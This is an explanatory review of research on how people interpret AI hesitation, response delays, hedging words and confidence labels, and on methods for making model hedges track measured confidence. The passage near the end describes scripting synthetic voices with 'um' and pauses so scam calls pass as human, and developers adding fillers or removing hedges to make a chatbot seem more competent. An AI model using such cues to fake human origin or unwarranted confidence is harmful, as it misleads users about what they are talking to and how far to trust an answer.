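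To check that the later part mattered less, Scalena and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the numbers in a trace. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changed numbers came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. The doubts a model writes after the jump therefore have little effect on its final answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that the word "wait" tends to introduce an alternative before a similar jump and a double-check after it.

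These findings are compatible. A single "wait" is weak evidence of whether the model has settled on an answer at that point, but a large number of them over a whole trace can be a modest sign that the answer is wrong. Similarly, a quiz speaker's "um" can be associated with a wrong answer without showing which part of the search went badly.

How many hesitation words count as a large number depends on the model. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models questions containing factual errors and found "wait" in over 95% of the traces from Qwen models, 17.6% of those from Mistral 4 Small and 2.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human speakers also differ widely in their use of fillers. Models express doubt in different words too, so *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds a separate list of hedging and checking words for each model before scoring its traces.

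Training also shifts the baseline. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested one model at different stages of training by planting errors in some pieces of reasoning and checking whether the model wrote "wait" soon afterwards. By the end, the model wrote "wait" after 25.4% of the passages without an error, up from 19.9%. It also noticed more of the planted errors, and the published figures imply that the rate after an error rose from about 47% to about 73%. "Wait" therefore became a better sign of a mistake, even though false alarms also became more common. A reader who had learned what the word meant from the earlier version would have misjudged it in the later one.

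How sure a reasoning trace sounds depends on more than single words. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another language model rate how decisive each step was, from 0 to 1. They first checked that its ratings resembled people's. One model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 76% of a set of legal questions right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its traces were about equally decisive on both, at 0.67 and 0.68.

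The team's measures of the model's internal confidence hardly did better than its wording. The one based on token probabilities was slightly higher on the expert questions (0.73) than on the legal ones (0.67), and a measure of whether the model would write a similar next step if it tried again fell only from 0.75 to 0.65. In short factual answers, the probabilities show uncertainty that the wording leaves out. In long reasoning, the model may be confident in each step even when the whole is wrong, so there may be less uncertainty for the wording to express.

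### What the user gets to see

A reasoning trace helps only people who can read it. People who run an open-weight model can read the whole trace, but several commercial services hide it or show only a short summary, which may leave out every "wait". This is also why most of the evidence on traces comes from open-weight models. Users of those commercial services are left with the response time and the final answer. The response time also depends on how busy the service is and whether the model stops to look something up, and the final answer may show none of the doubts in the trace.

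A user can also ask a model to explain its answer. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four closed models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) label what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as restating a pupil's words, and briefly justify each label. Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize", than explanations of right ones. "But" and "however" were about equally common in both. A program trained on the words in most of the explanations correctly predicted whether the label was right for 81% of the rest.

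Not all of this reflects doubt. In one of the team's examples of a wrong label, the model wrote in its explanation that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The "might" belongs to the pupil's idea, which the teacher was rephrasing, and doesn't show how sure the model was of its label. The program also learned words tied to particular labels, such as "verbatim", which usually accompanied a correct "restating" label. Since several models labelled the same remarks, some test explanations probably concerned remarks that were also in the program's training data.

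The program did best with explanations from GPT-5 and o3 and worst with those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suspect that wrong explanations look more like right ones as models write more fluently, which would make this sign less reliable over time.

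## What do people infer from the way an AI answers?

In experiments so far, many users have taken an AI's pauses, pace and phrasing as information about its answer, though not always in the way they would with a person. But a four-second delay may only mean that the server is busy, and a chatbot may open with "certainly" whatever the question. Users could learn to ignore such cues, much as listeners stop reading anything into a hesitation once they know that the speaker has trouble naming everyday objects.

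### Slow people and slow machines

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven online studies, conducted with 1,928 people before chatbots were common, on how response time affects trust in predictions from people and from algorithms. In a typical study, participants imagined that they were sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical program before forecasting how well a product would sell. They read each forecast along with a note on how long it had taken, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the third study, 486 participants rated the accuracy of these forecasts from 1 to 7, with the following averages.

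| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| A program | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants thought a slow colleague much more accurate than a fast one, but a slow program slightly less accurate than a fast one. The result for colleagues is the opposite of what Brennan and Williams found, since their listeners trusted prompt answers more. This is probably because quiz answers come from memory, so a delay suggests trouble remembering, while a sales forecast takes work, so a delay suggests that the colleague put in the effort.

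Efendić and colleagues explain the result for programs in a similar way. When they asked how hard it was to predict sales, 81% of participants said it was difficult for a person and 79% said it was easy for a program. Participants believed that a slow program had made more effort, but they gave it no credit for effort on an easy job. In two further studies, the team told participants how hard each forecast was. When only one or two useful facts were available, making the forecast hard, people rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones. With nine or ten facts, a delay made no difference to the ratings in one study and lowered them in the other.

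In most of these studies, participants read about a delay rather than waiting through one. The last study was more realistic because it involved money. Two hundred people saw a real program's forecasts for 12 football matches, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They chose three forecasts and earned five pence for each one that came true. Fast forecasts made up 63.5% of their choices. The researchers assigned the times at random, so speed could not help anyone pick the right forecasts.

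Experience with a slow program did not stop people from rating it lower. In another study, each participant saw 12 forecasts, either all fast or all slow. The slow program was rated 0.44 points below the fast one on the first forecast and 0.78 points below it on the last.

### Waiting for the first word

People may think giving careers advice is harder for a machine than adding up sales figures, and on this account they should give a slow machine some credit. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults do three tasks with a chatbot. Some did writing tasks, such as composing a slogan, and others gave advice, such as replying to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply, depending on the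 group, and then wrote at the same pace for everyone. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor.

Participants rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Neither their trust in the information nor the number of messages they sent differed reliably.

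Afterwards, the team asked the 140 participants who said they had noticed a delay what they had made of it. About 45% said it had made little or no difference, 31% had taken it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% had suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection. Participants suspected technical problems most often after the longest waits, so people don't simply equate a longer wait with more thought.

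The team's server had usually received the start of the reply long before it showed the first word, so participants were crediting the chatbot for a delay that a timer had added. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

Thoughtfulness ratings differed by only a third of a point, and people gave a single rating for all three tasks. They wrote their own prompts, so they didn't all read the same replies. The team excluded 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the planned time, which could have made the groups less comparable. Nobody checked the quality of the replies. The experiment shows that a pause can make a reply seem more considered, but not that it makes people more likely to believe it.

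### The same answer, shown two ways

Much stronger evidence on delivery comes from compar:IA, a public website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed chatbots answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one or declare a tie, and the site names the models only afterwards. Researchers and developers use votes like these to rank models, assuming that people are judging the text.

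In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) wanted to know whether delivery also affects the vote. Comparing fast and slow answers would not have told them, because long answers take longer to write, difficult questions tend to get long answers, and some of the strongest models are slow.

A money-saving feature of the site provided a better test. From March 2026, the site stored the first answers that models gave. When a visitor sent a model a question that it had recently answered for someone else, the software chose at random whether to have the model write a new answer, which appeared bit by bit (known as streaming), or to show a stored one. The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a software fault cut the pauses short. Half of the stored answers were complete within 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same questions typically took 4.3 seconds.

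This lottery separates delivery from content because chance decided which visitors got a stored answer. Those visitors had put the same question to the same model as the visitors who got a new answer, and the two groups did not differ in how often they had used the site or what time of day they visited. The stored answers were ones the model had written for earlier visitors. Chen and colleagues matched 93% of them word for word to an earlier answer in the site's public records, and they were on average only about 1% longer than new ones. A stored answer can be out of date, but leaving out questions that depend on the date hardly changed the result. Brennan and Williams had used the same logic when they edited the delays in their recordings.

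Stored answers won only 22% of the 474 votes in which people chose between a stored answer and a new one. After allowing for the question and the pair of models being compared, Chen and colleagues estimate that showing an answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points.

They also found 265 texts that had received votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. This comparison is weaker evidence on its own because the lottery did not decide which texts were in it, but it rules out the possibility that the stored texts lost because they happened to be worse.

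Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. The next table shows how many percentage points the result changed when an answer appeared at once.

| Outcome | All answers in the lottery | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won the vote | −25.8 | −27.3 |
| "Complete" | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| "Superficial" | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| "Incorrect" | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Arriving sooner doesn't make an answer less correct, so visitors who called the stored version incorrect were reacting to something other than its content. They didn't necessarily disbelieve any particular statement in it. The labels were optional, and Chen and colleagues point out that visitors may have used them to justify a preference they had already formed.

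Most visitors did not vote. Across all conversations in the lottery, including those without a vote, showing an answer immediately reduced the share it won by 1.5 points, from about 11%, and increased the share it lost by 2.3 points. The effect is proportionally smaller than in the votes alone. The questions were also unusual, because the lottery applied only when someone else had recently asked the same thing. Ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers, and many of the questions were short, such as asking for the capital of France. Schools and universities use the site heavily, so many of the voters were probably students.

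### Effort or easier reading?

The site's designers had expected fast answers to seem more fluent or reliable, as people's fast answers to quiz questions do. But people can't deliver several paragraphs in a third of a second, so habits learned from conversation may not apply.

One possible explanation is that people value work they can see. In experiments by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton in 2011, people who watched a travel website search for flights valued the service more than people who got the same results immediately. An answer that appears at once may seem to have taken no work. The other explanation is that text is easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace, while readers skim a block that arrives whole. Only the first explanation would mean that visitors were inferring something about the chatbot, as listeners do about a speaker.

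Stored answers lost 48 points when the two answers averaged more than 1,500 characters and 19 points when they averaged under 300, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. That fits the reading explanation, since short answers are easy to read however they arrive. But a separate test based on each answer's expected length found no clear trend.

Part of the penalty came from the contrast between the two answers, as a finished block of text may look canned next to an answer that is still growing. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were streamed. The rate for a stored answer was 3.0 percentage points lower next to a streamed one and 1.4 points lower next to another stored one. So contrast seems to account for about half of the drop, and something else for the rest.

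Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could decide between the explanations. Some readers would see an answer unfold at a readable pace, and others would see most of the same answer arrive in a final burst. The researchers would tell half of the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This warning should weaken the effect if people rate the burst lower because they think less effort went into it, but not if streaming just makes text easier to read.

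### Does a longer wait help?

Chen and colleagues found that slower answers won no more often than faster ones in 324,029 conversations in which both answers were streamed. They counted an answer as slower if it took longer than usual for that model and that amount of text. If visitors were rewarding visible effort, one might expect them to prefer slower answers.

Some answers may take longer because of their content, so the team also looked only at delays due to heavy traffic. They measured how slowly each model answered different questions from other visitors that day. On this estimate, doubling an answer's response time changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, which allows for a small benefit but not a large one.

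This doesn't contradict the experiment by Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word, whereas traffic on the French site also slowed everything after it. Their participants also rated thoughtfulness, while the French visitors chose between two answers. Still, the French results give designers a reason not to slow a chatbot down to make it look clever. When the first exchange took twice as long, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from another public collection, users were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. Some of those who stopped may have had what they needed, but that is no more likely when the server is busy.

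Votes can't register this cost when both answers are slow, because a vote only compares one with the other.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond to a chatbot's hedges much as they would to a person's. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Further analysis suggested that they had become less likely to accept wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

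People also distinguish between degrees of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people were willing to rely on an answer that began with each of several dozen phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 64% for "I believe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". (All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.) A mild hedge left most people willing to rely on the answer. The open models in Sadi and colleagues' study were scored on similarly mild hedges, such as "I think" and "might", and seldom used even those.

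Treating an AI's hedges as a sign of doubt helps people only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The person giving instructions could not see the AI's board, and in most conditions neither could the participants. With only the AI's original messages as evidence, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The AI had often just repeated the instruction back, which sounds like agreement but gives no evidence of understanding.

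The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to each message, and a hedge wherever the placement was wrong. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. However, the researchers could target the hedges this way only because they already knew which placements were wrong. In another condition, they hedged the placements the model was least certain about. Participants again deferred to the hedges, but they made no better decisions because the model's uncertainty poorly predicted its errors. Chatbots' own hedges track their errors only weakly, so everyday use probably resembles this condition more than the first.

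People also hedge to be polite, to avoid blame, or because a mistake would be serious, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns that readers may assume language models hedge for similar reasons. A doctor who learns that a pharmacist says "I think" out of tact can take that into account, but a chatbot, whose phrasing depends on its training and instructions, may have no such motive.

### Long answers and firm ones

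Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, so readers have to judge them by other features. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Few of them knew much about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had to rely on how the explanation sounded.

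| Model | Questions | Readers' AUROC | Model's own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The last column is based on the model's internal probabilities, which readers never saw. Readers did only slightly better than chance, although the model contained information that would have helped them a good deal.

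On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The team spread the questions evenly over the models' levels of confidence, so more of them were hard for the models than in an ordinary sample. Readers who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them. The AUROCs don't have this problem, because they don't change when readers overrate all answers alike.

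In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, in about nine words, and this difference could easily be chance. In the Tilburg quiz, speakers tended to be less sure of their answers when they used more words. Readers of chatbot answers seem to take length as a good sign, perhaps because a long explanation from a person shows that they know the subject. But a model can write a long, fluent explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

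The explanations in this experiment began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's ratings followed the wording. The team then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. These separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings of ordinary explanations did. But on the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answers, and these did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone without a better one. Across these experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time.

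A firm tone may also make readers less watchful. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's verdict and reasoning on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They also made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

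| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but they did not agree with the verdict more or say they trusted the system more. So asking users how much they trust a chatbot might not reveal that its tone affected them.

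Park and colleagues describe the figures in the first column as averages over the three kinds of faulty reasoning. But participants found an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, which averages about 58%. The figures in the table average 46%, so they must also include the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of participants wrongly reported an error. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, but probably not all of it, since the confident tone had its largest effect on explanations with a missing step. Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that models wrote without interference.

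This result may not apply to other subjects. Readers can't look up the answer to a moral question, and each participant judged only one verdict. A firm tone might have less influence on someone checking a sum.

### The missing comparison

On the French site, an answer's appearance depended on a random draw and a software fault, and its speed depended partly on how many other people were asking questions. In the laboratory, a server set the delay and a researcher chose the words. People reacted to all of these cues, though none had any connection with whether the answer was right. Listeners react the same way when a person hesitates in a quiz, but that hesitation reflects real difficulty in finding the answer.

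We don't know how much worse this makes people's judgement, because no experiment seems to have had the same listeners judge people and machines answering the same questions. Efendić and colleagues came closest, but they compared forecasts, and most of their sales and student forecasts were invented, so no one could be right or wrong about them. The Tilburg listeners judged how sure speakers were, not whether they were right. Vuillaume's observers, who had only another woman's behaviour to judge from, separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53. People who read explanations by language models scored higher, at 0.59 to 0.60, but a silent key press and a written explanation are too different to tell from these numbers which is easier to judge.

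People may not be much better at spotting wrong answers from a person than from a chatbot. Human speakers give more signs of whether they know the answer, especially in how long they take, but listeners may not make full use of them. To test this, researchers could record people answering quiz questions, have a model answer the same ones, and select answers so that both are right equally often. Listeners would then estimate the chance that each answer was right. Another group could hear the human answers with their delays shuffled at random, which would show how much of the listeners' success came from timing.

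No one has followed users for long enough to see whether they stop reading meaning into a chatbot's delivery. The only sign so far points the other way, since people grew more sensitive to a program's speed over 12 forecasts. With reasoning models, some of the delay does reflect how hard the problem was for the model, so a user who has learned to ignore a chatbot's pauses would miss a real warning. None of these experiments tested whether users can tell such a pause from a slow connection.

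## Can machines be given honest hesitation?

A chatbot's pauses depend largely on things like server load, but designers could try to make a machine hesitate only when its answer is uncertain. Swerts and colleagues proposed this in 2003 as a practical use for their quiz findings. In their example, someone asks a talking computer who invented the telephone, and it looks up the answer on the web. The computer might mishear "telephone" as "telegraph". Even if it heard correctly, it would find the names of Reis, Bourseul and Gray as well as Bell. Swerts and colleagues thought that people might accept a wrong answer more readily if the computer had made clear that its answer was uncertain.

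They had animated characters in mind, because a character with a voice and a face can use all the cues that their speakers had used. They planned to copy some of the filmed speakers' expressions onto a synthetic face and repeat the listening experiment with it. Software can make a voice sound doubtful, as Goupil and colleagues did with invented words, but making the doubt appear at the right moments is harder.

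Much of the work on artificial hesitation has aimed to improve conversation with machines rather than to signal what they know. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that artificial disfluencies make people more engaged with a machine, make its speech seem more natural and help manage turns in a conversation. An "um" that only has to sound natural needs no connection with what the machine knows, but designers who want it to warn listeners must first find a way to measure how sure the machine is.

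### Adding "um" to a fluent voice

Jacka and colleagues tested how a hesitant voice affects people's opinion of a machine and the way they talk to it. They analysed data from 56 native English speakers in Ireland who played an online game with a computer partner. The two players took turns naming a picture on a grid for the other to pick out. Thirty people had a partner that named its pictures fluently, and 26 had one that said "uh" or "um" first. The researchers had prepared all the synthetic speech in advance, so the hesitations did not come from any difficulty the machine had.

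Before the game, the two groups rated their partner's competence and dependability about equally. Afterwards, the fluent partner's rating had fallen and the hesitant partner's had stayed the same. Ratings of how human and how flexible the partner seemed showed no reliable difference. Jacka and colleagues describe the hesitant partner as seeming more competent, but this is true only by comparison, since its rating didn't rise.

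The researchers had expected the hesitant voice to do worse. They tentatively suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither player could see every picture. Players also got no feedback on their choices, so they had little besides the voice to go by. In the Koç University studies, viewers rated disfluent speakers as less knowledgeable, but they were judging whether a person knew the way somewhere.

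The team also looked at how players spoke to the machine. Suppose a player has to name a small bone, and the grid also contains a larger one. Saying "the small bone" helps if both partners can see the larger bone, but "small" tells the partner nothing useful if only the player can see it. Jacka and colleagues predicted that a hesitant partner would make players think harder about what the partner could see, so they would say "small" less often in the second case. Players tended to say it more often, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish an effect. Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because players might have been ignoring their partner's view or giving extra detail to a partner that seemed to be struggling.

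Jacka and colleagues warn against using hesitation this way in healthcare, education or finance, where it could give people a false idea of how well a machine understands them. Their experiment shows the risk, because the "um" seems to have protected the machine's reputation even though it contained no information about the machine.

### Hesitation as a disguise

A synthetic voice that hesitates could be useful to scammers. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, scripted the opening lines of four scam calls, such as a fake call from a bank, with "uh", "um", short pauses and repetitions. They recorded each script in an American man's voice and in a synthetic male voice, once calmly and once urgently. Twenty-two Americans then labelled each of the 16 clips human, AI or unsure.

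Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, but this can't be compared directly with guessing because the team counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. Their ability to tell the voices apart was about zero on a measure that separates it from a general leaning towards one label. The most common label was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

When listeners explained their choices, many treated fillers, pauses and stumbles as signs of a person, and some distrusted voices that were too smooth. The fillers couldn't help them, because both versions of each script had the same ones. The study was small and used only two human speakers, who read out hesitations that somebody else had written. A person who says "um" while really searching for a word may still sound different from a machine. But human scammers often work from scripts too, and it is easy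 to add an "um" to a script.

### Measuring how sure a model is

One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and check how often its answers contradict each other. Suppose a model, asked ten times who illustrated *Jip en Janneke*, names Westendorp seven times and Schmidt three times. The estimated confidence in a Westendorp answer is the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it, which is six out of nine, or 67%. For a Schmidt answer, it is two out of nine, or 22%. Another model judges whether answers contradict each other, so they needn't use the same words.

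Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used such estimates to train three small open-weight models. They had each model answer 5,654 factual questions ten times each, estimated the confidence in each answer and matched it to a hedge, using research on the probabilities people associate with particular words. A confidence of 55% to 70% became "likely", 20% to 30% became "unlikely", and anything above 90% became "certain". Another model then added the hedge to the answer, which would give "It is likely that Fiep Westendorp drew the pictures" in the example above.

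Finally, the team trained each model on its own hedged answers, a method they call faithful uncertainty tuning. It needs no information about which answers are right, because it is meant to change only the wording.

To test the result, the team had GPT-5 rate how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. A claim's score is 1 minus the gap between this rating and the model's measured confidence, so a perfect match scores 1, and a claim that sounds certain but has a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.3. The team averaged the scores within each band of confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.95 in the highest band and 0.05 in the lowest, and averages 0.5 across all bands.

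| Model | No instruction | Asked to express uncertainty | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points on any of them.

Some of the hedges would confuse an ordinary reader. The questions were hard, and after tuning, OLMo 2 13B put "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers. One reply was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The scoring treats this as a very weak guess that Michell was the director, but most people would read it as a firm statement that he wasn't. Someone with so little confidence in a name would normally say "I don't know". The accuracy figures don't reveal this problem because the team counted an answer as right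 if the correct name appeared anywhere in it.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a hedge can match a model's confidence perfectly and still be wrong about the world. If a model names Schmidt ten times out of ten, the tuning trains it to say that she is certainly the artist, even if she isn't. Even so, in tests by Tao and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers predicted errors better than the models' wording did, so hedges that followed that agreement exactly should be more informative than the ones models use by default.

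Collecting and comparing ten answers is too slow for everyday use, so the team trained the models to predict the result. When a tuned model answers a question, nothing measures its confidence. The hedge is a learned habit, and it may go wrong on unfamiliar kinds of question, since the team tried only short factual ones.

### Asking a model to hedge

Developers can also give a model written instructions, which takes fewer resources than training. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, using a similar score. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. A simple request to hedge helped a little, so the team tried adding 12 strategies that were more elaborate.

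One prompt told the model to speak conversationally and allowed it to use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess", but only when they matched its actual confidence. Five models scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher with this prompt than with the simple request. Promising the model a reward for matching its wording to its confidence worked about as well.

A model writes "uh" as quickly as any other short word, so the fillers in these replies were not delays. Clark and Fox Tree's claim that "uh" is an ordinary word is true of a language model, though it may be doubtful for people.

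Liu and colleagues did better with their own method, MetaFaith, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote standing instructions for other models. The best of these described the model as very good at judging its own confidence and gave examples of hedges with matching probabilities. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74.

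Most of the improvement came from showing the models which words go with which probabilities. The team considers the language about self-knowledge crucial, but when they removed it and kept the examples of hedges, the same two models still scored 0.68 to 0.69.

Three graduate students who work on language models compared answers from three models to 40 questions and preferred the MetaFaith versions in 83% of the 120 comparisons. They judged which answers conveyed confidence more helpfully, but did not assess whether the hedges stopped them from believing something false.

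The two teams' scores aren't comparable, because each team used its own software to rate the wording. With no instruction to hedge, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 in Eikema and colleagues' test and 0.32 in Liu and colleagues' test, although both tests used questions from the same collection.

### A voice, a word or a number?

Spoken hesitation has some advantages over a label on a screen. A driver who asks a machine a question can't look at a label, and people hear doubt in a voice within a fraction of a second. Hesitation can also show which part of an answer is doubtful, as when the speaker in Tilburg paused in the middle of "Westendorp", while a label usually covers the whole reply.

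But an "um" has too many possible meanings. In the witness interviews, "uh" and similar sounds were almost worthless as signs of error, so people listening to a long spoken answer would be right to ignore them. Even a machine that hesitated only when it was unsure might seem dishonest and lose trust, since listeners in the experiment by Goupil and colleagues heard much the same voice as both unsure and lying.

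Numbers avoid some of these problems. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 13B to produce a number instead of a hedge, and the numbers matched the model's confidence slightly better than the hedges did (0.81 compared with 0.78). But people interpret these numbers differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" will probably check less than someone who expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong.

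The team then showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some answers had a label of high or low confidence, either below the text or in a more prominent bubble, and others had a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Others had icons for the sources, with or without a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", and some had nothing extra.

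People who saw an indicator of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw an indicator of low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference is small, and none of the four types of indicator produced reliably different ratings from the others. Once people were told whether the answer was right, their trust depended almost entirely on correctness, and the type of indicator no longer mattered.

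People may have paid little attention to the indicators because they had no decision to make. Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." changed what people did when they had questions to answer. Warren and colleagues also tested only text. A fairer test of spoken cues would give people the same answers with the same measured confidence in three forms: a hesitant voice, a fluent voice that says "I'm about 60% sure", and a number on a screen. Researchers could then compare how many wrong and how many right answers each group rejected.

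### Who gains from faking it?

The next table applies the conditions for an honest signal to each design.

| Design | What produces the cue | How people read it | Who could gain by faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um" in a scripted voice | The script | As a sign of a person, or of a partner suited to the task | Scammers, and companies that want their machine to seem competent |
| Instruction to hedge or say "uh" | The model's choice of words, which follows its confidence loosely | As doubt, if the hedge is clear | Developers who want a model to seem modest without testing whether its hedges fit |
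| Training on measured confidence | A learned link with how often the model repeats an answer | As doubt for "likely", but probably as denial for "impossible" | Developers who leave out hedges that put users off |
| Number or label | Whatever calculation the developer chooses | In several conflicting ways | Developers who show high figures to win trust |

None of these cues is an index, because all of them are easy to fake. A person who bluffs in a quiz has to hide the time spent searching, but a developer can add an "um" or remove a hedge by changing a line of instructions. Hedges make users less confident in a system, while the added "um" in the naming game seems to have improved the machine's reputation. A company that wanted high ratings might therefore add hesitations that make its product appealing and remove hedges that would warn people about a doubtful answer.

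Users lose trust in an AI when they find out it was overconfident, though users of real chatbots often never find out. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale when people learned that an answer with a confidence indicator had been wrong, and it fell further if the indicator had shown high confidence. One interviewee said that such an error would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

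Machines are easier to check than people in one respect. A person asked the same question 20 times will remember the first answer, but an outsider can ask a chatbot the question in 20 separate conversations, see how often the answers agree and compare this with how sure each one sounds. This works even for closed models, because it needs only their answers. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 do the comparisons for roughly 1,000 questions. A consumer group or regulator could publish such results, so individual users wouldn't have to catch the errors themselves.

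This test would not catch a model that names Schmidt every time and says it is certain. To catch one, the testers would need questions whose answers they already know, and they would have to keep those questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.
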